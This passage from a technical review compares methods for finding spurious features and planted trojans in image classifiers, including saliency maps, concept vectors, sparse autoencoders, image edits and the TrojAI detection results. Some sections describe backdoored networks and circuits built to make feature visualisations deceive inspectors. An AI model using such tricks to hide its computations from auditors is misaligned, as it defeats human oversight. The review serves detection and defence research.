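The competition entries also failed to identify styles. *FEUD = Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion* (Moore and Shriver, 2024) lists the captions that its method wrote for the 12 known triggers. They include a clownfish in the water, a green star and a fork, but none of the four styles. For the jaguar style, which triggers "vizsla" (a breed of dog), the caption describes a dog in the grass with a toy. For elephant skin, which triggers "ice cream", it describes a plate of food with a banana. In both cases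 the search seems to have moved towards the class itself or something that commonly goes with it, although FEUD penalises resemblance to the target class.

Casper and colleagues suggest that either current methods can't draw styles in a way people understand, or survey participants can't recognise these particular styles. The two explanations call for different remedies, and an investigator could find out which is true by showing people ordinary photographs in the right style and asking the same eight-option question. If people still fail, the problem is the question rather than the synthesis method.

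### Features that nobody suspects

Competition entrants knew that the secret triggers existed and were natural objects. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied people who had no such warning. The researchers trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each flawed classifier, one class depended on a planted feature: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

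To confirm that the planting had worked, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = share of pictures that the classifier assigns to class c after someone adds the feature, among pictures it didn't assign to c before

A classifier counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The score can be calculated from the winning class alone, so anyone who already suspects the tag can test that suspicion by querying the classifier. The study examines whether explanations would lead someone to suspect the tag in the first place.

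Four kinds of gradient-based saliency map took part. The researchers compared maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They treated values above 0.75 as high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. These are the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays, using the simplest kind of map and the kind that marked the tag most clearly:

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
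|---|---|---|
| Flawed classifier, tag present, with an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal classifier, tag present, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Flawed classifier with normal classifier, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The saliency maps mark the tag when the classifier relies on it, and only somewhat less clearly when it doesn't. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map even more closely for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A marked tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

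The last row of the table covers an investigator who has only pictures without the tag. The guided backpropagation maps of the two classifiers look much alike, so they don't reveal the flaw. Plain gradient maps differ more, but an investigator who has only the flawed classifier can't see that difference, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still help to detect unknown spurious features, based on how far explanations of flawed and normal classifiers diverge. But even a real divergence can be of no use to an investigator who has no normal classifier for comparison.

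The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. None of the saliency methods revealed it reliably, even when the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures a network's response to named concepts. It detected the tag and the stripes if they were among the concepts tested, but not the blur, and its scores for the other concepts did not reveal the flaws.

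They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings for a flawed classifier:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
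|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less willing to recommend the flawed classifier, but only those given both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected it. People shown influential training pictures also gave the normal classifier a median rating of 3, so this rating may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than a discovered flaw.

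Every explanation method in this survey required gradients or access to the network's internals, and none generated or edited pictures. The results therefore provide little evidence about methods that can reveal a feature that nobody has suggested. The competition provides better evidence, since its entrants found spoons and chairs that nobody had mentioned.

### Counterfactual images and known reliance

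Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same idea to edited photographs. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls an edit that changes the classifier's answer a true counterfactual if it changes a feature that belongs to the class, and a false counterfactual if it changes a spurious feature. With a classifier that associates smiling with a copyright tag, adding a smile gives a true counterfactual and adding the tag gives a false one. The names can mislead, because the false counterfactuals are the ones that show an auditor which spurious features the classifier uses.

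A method can have a high flip rate without making such discoveries. Suppose the classifier uses both the smile and the tag, and a method edits only the mouth in 100 photographs. All 100 edits may change the classifier's answer without revealing that it also uses the tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends a varied set of edits for each photograph that together reveal all the relevant features. Ideally, each edit changes only one concept. A benchmark can measure this by counting the photographs in which at least one edit changes only the planted feature.

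Retesting edits on a newly trained copy of the classifier, as in the copyright-tag experiment described earlier, exposes edits that rely on invisible noise. But an edit that changes the smile could pass this check without revealing the tag. Bender and colleagues also use synthetic pictures for which they know the hidden variables, such as an object's position, so a program can record exactly what each edit changed. Their method, SCE, usually produced only one or two distinct edits per photograph, so an auditor would have to look for a third feature in other photographs and might not find it.

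Finding the feature also matters for fixing the classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that standard ways of removing a spurious feature assume someone has labelled it. This is the same difficulty Adebayo and colleagues found, because nobody can label a feature they don't suspect.

Another test is whether an explanation helps repair the classifier. Bender and colleagues retrained classifiers using SCE's edits, and the retraining reduced their reliance on spurious features and raised their accuracy. This test measures something users care about. But extra training pictures may help regardless of what they show, so a fair comparison would retrain another copy of the classifier on the same number of irrelevant edits.

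### Are planted features easier to find?

Casper and colleagues warn that training a trojan into a network tends to create an unusually strong link, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real flaw. Each patch worked in at least 92% of pictures, which supports this. But people recognised the natural features more often than the patches, even though the natural features worked less than half as often. The styles were about as strong as the patches, but people hardly ever recognised them. In this benchmark, success seems to have depended more on what a method could draw than on how strongly the network responded.

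The secret triggers fit this pattern. Four of the five entrants found the weakest trigger, the chair, which worked in 17.6% of cases, while three found the strongest, the potted plant, which worked in 40.0%. Four triggers are too few for a firm conclusion, and even the weakest is strong compared with a feature that shifts a score by a few hundredths.

A planted feature can also stand out because it has nothing to do with the class. People easily notice a fork in a synthetic picture of a cicada, but a bird feeder in a picture of a hummingbird looks normal, and they may not report it. Tests on real flaws avoid this problem. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on nine misleading combinations of objects that earlier researchers had found by hand in ImageNet classifiers. It found natural pictures that misled the classifier in all nine cases, and in most cases the pictures resembled the known examples.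 But this test only checks whether a method can rediscover flaws that people have already found.

The survey made the task easier in other ways. The researchers ran each method on a class they knew had a trigger, while an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 classes to search. Every question also included the right answer, and recognising a fork among eight options is easier than thinking of one when looking at a blurry metallic shape.

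The 49% also doesn't measure how often a method would raise a false alarm. To measure that, the survey would need classes without a planted feature and an option for "none of these". Suppose a method finds the trigger in half of the affected classes but also suggests a convincing false trigger in 10% of the others. If 12 out of 1,000 classes were affected, it would produce 6 correct findings and about 99 false ones. The follow-up tests would take far more work than the search.

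### Tests that use only queries

All nine synthesis methods and all five competition entries used gradients, the network's internals or both. The benchmark therefore shows what an investigator with that access can find, but not how much less they would find with only the scores. The only score-based methods it covers are six ways of making saliency maps, all tested on pictures that already contained the trigger. SAIA's 130 composed models, described earlier, are a more direct test of a query-only search.

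A team could close part of this gap by running the trojaned network without using its gradients. It could paste each of 1,000 everyday objects into 50 photographs, which would take 50,000 queries and cost 120 dollars at the price used earlier. Each query returns scores for all the classes, so one run would cover them all. If a pasted chair worked as often as the organisers' chairs did, the network would label about 9 of its 50 photographs "coho salmon", which would be easy to notice.

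With 1,000 objects and 1,000 classes, some odd results would occur by chance, so the team should repeat the promising ones on new photographs. The test would also miss any object not on its list. Styles need a separate run, which could redraw 50 photographs in each of 100 styles for another 12 dollars. Elephant skin worked every time the researchers tried it, so if it were on the list, the classifier should label nearly all 50 photographs "ice cream".

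## Comparing with methods that read the network's internals

An investigator who has the classifier's file, rather than just paid access to it, doesn't have to guess which objects to paste. A network turns a picture into activations layer by layer and the last activations into scores, so examining the file may show which features the network has learned to recognise. But recognising a feature doesn't mean the network uses it for a particular class.

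### Grad-CAM and inner neurons

A late layer of a typical image network consists of channels, small grids that each record where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its influence on the raw score z_c of a class and adds the channels up. With A_k(i) for the activation of channel k at position i:

w_k = average over positions of ( gradient of z_c with respect to A_k(i) )

map(i) = the larger of 0 and ( sum over channels of w_k × A_k(i) )

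This takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 4,357 queries for the sliding square described earlier. But the map is coarse. With a 7 × 7 grid and a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, which may include both hull and water. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that a bright patch over an aircraft's wing doesn't show whether the network has learned the wing's shape, its markings or something that usually appears nearby.

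Grad-CAM also explains only one picture at a time. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, argue that such maps can depend too little on the classifier. A panda on a chair and a queen on a throne may get similar maps because their outlines are similar, although the network processes them very differently. Their alternative adjusts many random samples towards a class and accumulates the gradients into a single picture for that class. When a classifier had a planted trigger, these pictures contained traces of the trigger. The method needs gradients, but it doesn't need a photograph that contains the trigger.

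Visualising an inner neuron works like the search for a high-scoring picture, but it maximises one neuron's activation instead of a class score. The resulting picture may show fur or a wheel, which suggests that the network can detect that feature. The picture doesn't show whether the neuron affects the score for "boat".

### Concept vectors

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts from a named concept. The investigator collects pictures with and without it, records the activations a(x) of one layer for each picture x, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector v points from the group without the concept towards the group with it. The directional derivative then measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v:

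S(x) = limit as ε → 0 of ( z_c(a(x) + εv) − z_c(a(x)) ) / ε = ( gradient of z_c at a(x) ) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

A concept vector can also represent other things that tend to appear with the concept. Suppose the invented boat classifier's last layer has one number each for hull, water and sky, with weights of 1, 3 and 0. A simple way to make a concept vector is to take the average activations for pictures with the concept and subtract the average for pictures without it. Water appears in 90% of pictures with sky and 10% of pictures without, so the vector for sky is (0, 0.8, 1). The boat score's directional derivative along this vector is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, compared with 1 for the hull, although the classifier ignores sky. Example pictures in which sky and water vary independently would give the vector (0, 0, 1) and the correct answer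 of 0. The same error occurs in trained networks, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, where TCAV gave colour a high score although it had no effect.

*TextCAVs* describes how to make the vectors from words instead of example pictures. The method trains two linear layers. The first, h, converts CLIP's numbers for a picture into the classifier's activations for the same picture, and the second converts them back. Training penalises conversion errors and any change after a round trip. The round trip also works for text, for which the classifier has no activations of its own. After training:

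v = h( CLIP's numbers for the phrase )

S = ( last-layer weights for class c ) · v

The raw score is just a weighted sum of the last activations, so S is the same for every picture. Once h is ready, testing another phrase requires no pictures or further runs of the classifier.

The researchers tried this on chest X-rays. They trained a classifier on data that excluded every patient with a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by S. Of the top 50 sentences for "collapsed lung", 44 mentioned support devices and 2 related to a collapsed lung. For a classifier trained on all the data, the counts were 13 and 28.

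The 13 sentences are harder to interpret. They could mean that the ordinary classifier also uses support devices, that the conversion h is imperfect, or that the gradient is noisy, and the ranking doesn't show which. Anyone who thought to check for the planted bias could also have found it from the outputs alone, because the biased classifier separated collapsed lungs from other cases with an AUC of 0.81 on test data with the same bias, but only 0.68 on ordinary test data.

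### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each list of activations a as a much longer list u in which most numbers are close to zero:

u = the larger of 0 and ( W₁a + b₁ ), for each number in the list

reconstruction = W₂u + b₂

Each number in u is called a latent. Sharma trained one on a network that identifies 70 families of aircraft, minimising:

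loss = average squared error of the reconstruction + 0.01 × average size of the latents

The network's last stage gives 49 lists of 768 activations per picture, so the 8,000 training pictures gave 392,000 lists. The autoencoder encoded each list as 8,192 latents and preserved 99.8% of the variation. Some latents matched recognisable parts, such as the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed, such as one that responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on Boeing 737s.

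Sharma tested eight latents on the 50 picture patches that activated each one most. Blurring these patches lowered the correct class's score more than blurring random patches did, but setting the latent to zero had a much smaller effect. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over several latents and positions. Blurring also removes everything in the patch, including features that the latent doesn't represent, and a random patch may contain only tarmac. The blurring test is therefore stronger evidence that the region matters than that the landing gear does.

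Even the name of a latent can be wrong, because the patch where it is most active is often not the one that activates it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found this in CLIP's image network, where every patch can draw on information from the whole picture. A latent for a "roaring face", for example, needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Their method traces each activation back to the patches that cause it. Inserting those patches into pictures restored the activation better than inserting the patches where the latent was most active.

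*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders find interpretable latents in image encoders, multimodal models and diffusion models. But a latent's association with a behaviour doesn't measure its influence on that behaviour. In language models, according to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a latent with a stronger association need not have a larger effect when someone changes it.

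### What each method can answer

| Method | Can it suggest a feature absent from every image at hand? | What it shows about the output | Does it work with scores only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Which regions influence one score | No |
| Inner-neuron visualisation | Yes | Nothing by itself | No |
| TCAV | No, it needs examples | The effect of a tiny step in the activations | No |
| TextCAVs | Yes, if someone lists the phrase | The effect of a tiny step in the activations | No |
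| Sparse autoencoder | No | Nothing until someone changes a latent | No |
| Search with a generator | Yes, if the generator can draw it | That the whole picture scores highly | Yes |
| Editing one named feature | Yes, if someone names it | The effect of the edit, including any collateral change | Yes |

Only the approach in the last row comes close to measuring reliance as defined at the start. Changing a latent or moving along a concept vector is also an intervention, but it puts the network in a state that may not correspond to any picture.

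Methods that read a network's internals don't work directly on a commercial service that returns only scores. An outsider can train a copy on the service's answers and inspect that instead, but the copy may compute its answers differently. Wan and colleagues consider methods that simulate alternative inputs to be particularly suitable for black-box models.

| Method | Runs of the classifier | Training | Data to collect or label |
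|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass per picture | None | None |
| Inner-neuron visualisation | Often hundreds of gradient steps per picture | None | None |
| TCAV | One per example picture and one gradient per class picture | A small linear classifier for each concept | Example pictures of every concept |
| TextCAVs | One per training picture, then none | Two linear layers | Unlabelled pictures and a list of phrases |
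| Sparse autoencoder | One per training picture | One autoencoder per layer | Unlabelled pictures, and people to name the latents |
| Editing one named feature | 140 queries to detect an effect of 0.10 | None with an existing editor | Pictures to edit, and people to check the edits |

With 100 example pictures per concept, testing 1,000 concepts with TCAV would take 100,000 labelled pictures. TextCAVs needs no labelled concept pictures, but the researchers trained its two layers for an ImageNet classifier on about 256,000 pictures, a fifth of ImageNet's training set. The last row assumes, as in the earlier calculation, that individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. Its queries would cost about 34 cents at the price used before.

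### Same outputs, different insides

Two networks can give the same score to every possible picture and still work differently. Suppose network A has one unit for "hull" and one for "water", and network B has units p = hull + water and q = water:

A: log-odds of "boat" = −2 + hull + 3 × water

B: log-odds of "boat" = −2 + p + 2q

Both formulas give the same result for every picture, but someone who looks inside and switches off the unit that responds only to water will get different results for the two. In a picture with a hull and water, A's score falls from 0.881 to 0.269, while B's falls only to 0.500 because p still carries some information about water.

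No set of queries can tell A from B. We don't need to tell them apart to measure reliance, because removing the water from the picture lowers both scores by 0.612. But the difference matters to someone who wants to repair the network by removing a unit, or to predict what it will learn next.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody can query every possible picture. Suppose network C behaves like A except that a small yellow sticker always makes it answer "boat". If one photograph in a million shows such a sticker, a test on 100,000 random photographs would cost 240 dollars and have a 90% chance of including no stickers. The investigator would then conclude that A and C behave identically. Someone who looked inside C might notice a unit with a large weight and no obvious purpose, and discover the sticker's effect by investigating it.

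*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a clue that can be found in a network's weights. If a trigger works in every picture, the network has to choose the trigger's target class whatever else the picture shows. In networks where the inputs to the last layer can't be negative, that class therefore tends to have unusually large positive weights in that layer. Adding up each class's weights and looking for an outlier can narrow 1,000 classes to one without querying the network, although it doesn't reveal the trigger.

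### Why internal explanations need checks of their own

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, so they mostly traced the picture's outlines. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Akhtar and Jalwana observe that failures are more common among methods designed to produce sharply detailed maps.

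Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a six-unit circuit whose output unit responds to feathers in photographs but shows a donut when someone visualises it. A small classifier inside the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.49% accuracy, and the circuit passes on the "feather" signal for photographs and the "donut" signal for synthetic pictures. The researchers used such circuits to change the visualisations of a whole layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The trick resembles the one that made LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

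A second method, which needs no such classifier, adds units that stay inactive for photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that visualisation produces. This method made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer look almost the same without changing the network's accuracy.

Both tricks need someone who intends to deceive, so the researchers also tested an unmodified network. They compared its activations for visualisations of a class with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore activate the right final unit through different earlier activations from those that photographs produce.

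Their proofs concern what the most and least activating pictures can reveal about a function f. Someone who knows only these two pictures and their values f_max and f_min can always guess the midpoint for any other picture and be wrong by at most:

( f_max − f_min ) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another network with the same two extremes can always make the rule's error at least this large. For example, the boat classifier's highest-scoring picture has a hull and water, and its lowest has neither. Swapping the two weights, to 3 for the hull and 1 for water, leaves both extremes and their scores unchanged, but a lake without a boat now scores 0.269 instead of 0.731. The limit also applies to high-scoring pictures found through queries, since it doesn't depend on how someone found them.

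Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They also suggest combining visualisations with real pictures, but warn that real pictures can mislead too. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) confirms this with an attack that changes both the synthetic visualisations and the real pictures that produce the strongest activations. Another attack manipulates whole circuits, the groups of connected units that researchers use to explain a computation.

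Later work has only partly answered the criticism. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference pictures, instead of seeking the highest activation. The proofs about extremes don't directly cover this approach, and the network should process the resulting pictures more like natural ones. But the method needs reference pictures, so it is less suited to finding a feature that none of them contains. Comparing its activations with those of photographs would also be a lenient test, because the method optimises for that similarity.

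### What the TrojAI programme found

The most extensive comparison comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams received trained networks and had to identify which contained a trojan. Reese and colleagues' final report describes two main strategies.

Weight analysis calculates statistics from a network's weights, without running any pictures through it, and feeds them to a detector trained on many clean and trojaned networks. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that changes the network's prediction, usually by following gradients. It relies on how the network's outputs respond to inputs, though it isn't query-only. The table shows the AUCs for separating trojaned from clean networks.

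| Round | Linear weight analysis | Best listed trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The first object detection round used two network designs and one dataset, which favours a detector that learns from examples. The 2023 round was more varied, and linear weight analysis did little better than guessing. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful strategy overall, especially as the networks grew, but it is slow and can miss large or complex triggers. For object detectors, older inversion methods averaged 50 hours per network when the limit was ten minutes, so one team had to design a faster search.

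Weight analysis is also harder because networks that behave identically can have different lists of weights. Reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, changes the list but not the outputs. Sorting the weights before analysis raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers trained from random starting weights. But sorting discards information about position, and for one group of ResNets in the 2022 image round it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

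Weight analysis gives only a probability that something is wrong. Trigger inversion produces a pattern that anyone can test, but the pattern doesn't prove sabotage, because ordinary networks also rely on spurious features and a detector may flag these "natural trojans". Such false alarms can still be useful when auditing which features a network uses.

The TrojAI evaluators trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". The latents changed when the trigger appeared, but ordinary inputs produced similar differences, so the evaluators couldn't conclude that any latent represented the trojan.

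### Letting internals propose and inputs confirm

Reese and colleagues suggest screening networks by their weights and then using trigger inversion to verify the suspicious ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks contain a trojan, and the screening flags 90% of these and 10% of the clean ones. Trigger inversion, which is slower, then has to examine 108 networks instead of 1,000. It will find at most nine of the ten trojans, because the screening missed one.

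Candidate features can likewise be found inside the network and then tested with queries. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for spurious features, testing them on photographs without the object. For the X-ray classifier, TextCAVs could reduce 5,000 sentences to 20 distinct candidates, such as "breathing tube". An investigator would then add tubes to X-rays that lack them, remove them from others, and apply the controls described earlier. With 130 edits per candidate, this takes 5,200 queries and costs about 12 dollars. Testing all 5,000 sentences would take 1.3 million queries, and more would be needed to rule out the larger number of chance findings. It is sensible to reserve part of the budget for features outside the shortlist, which may omit some that the classifier uses.

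Internals can also help explain why an edit had no effect. If adding a tube doesn't change the score, the investigator can check whether the latent or unit that responds to real tubes also responds to the edited ones. If it does, the network probably recognises tubes without using them for this class. If it doesn't, the edited tubes may not be realistic enough, and the investigator should repeat the test with better edits or real X-rays before ruling tubes out.
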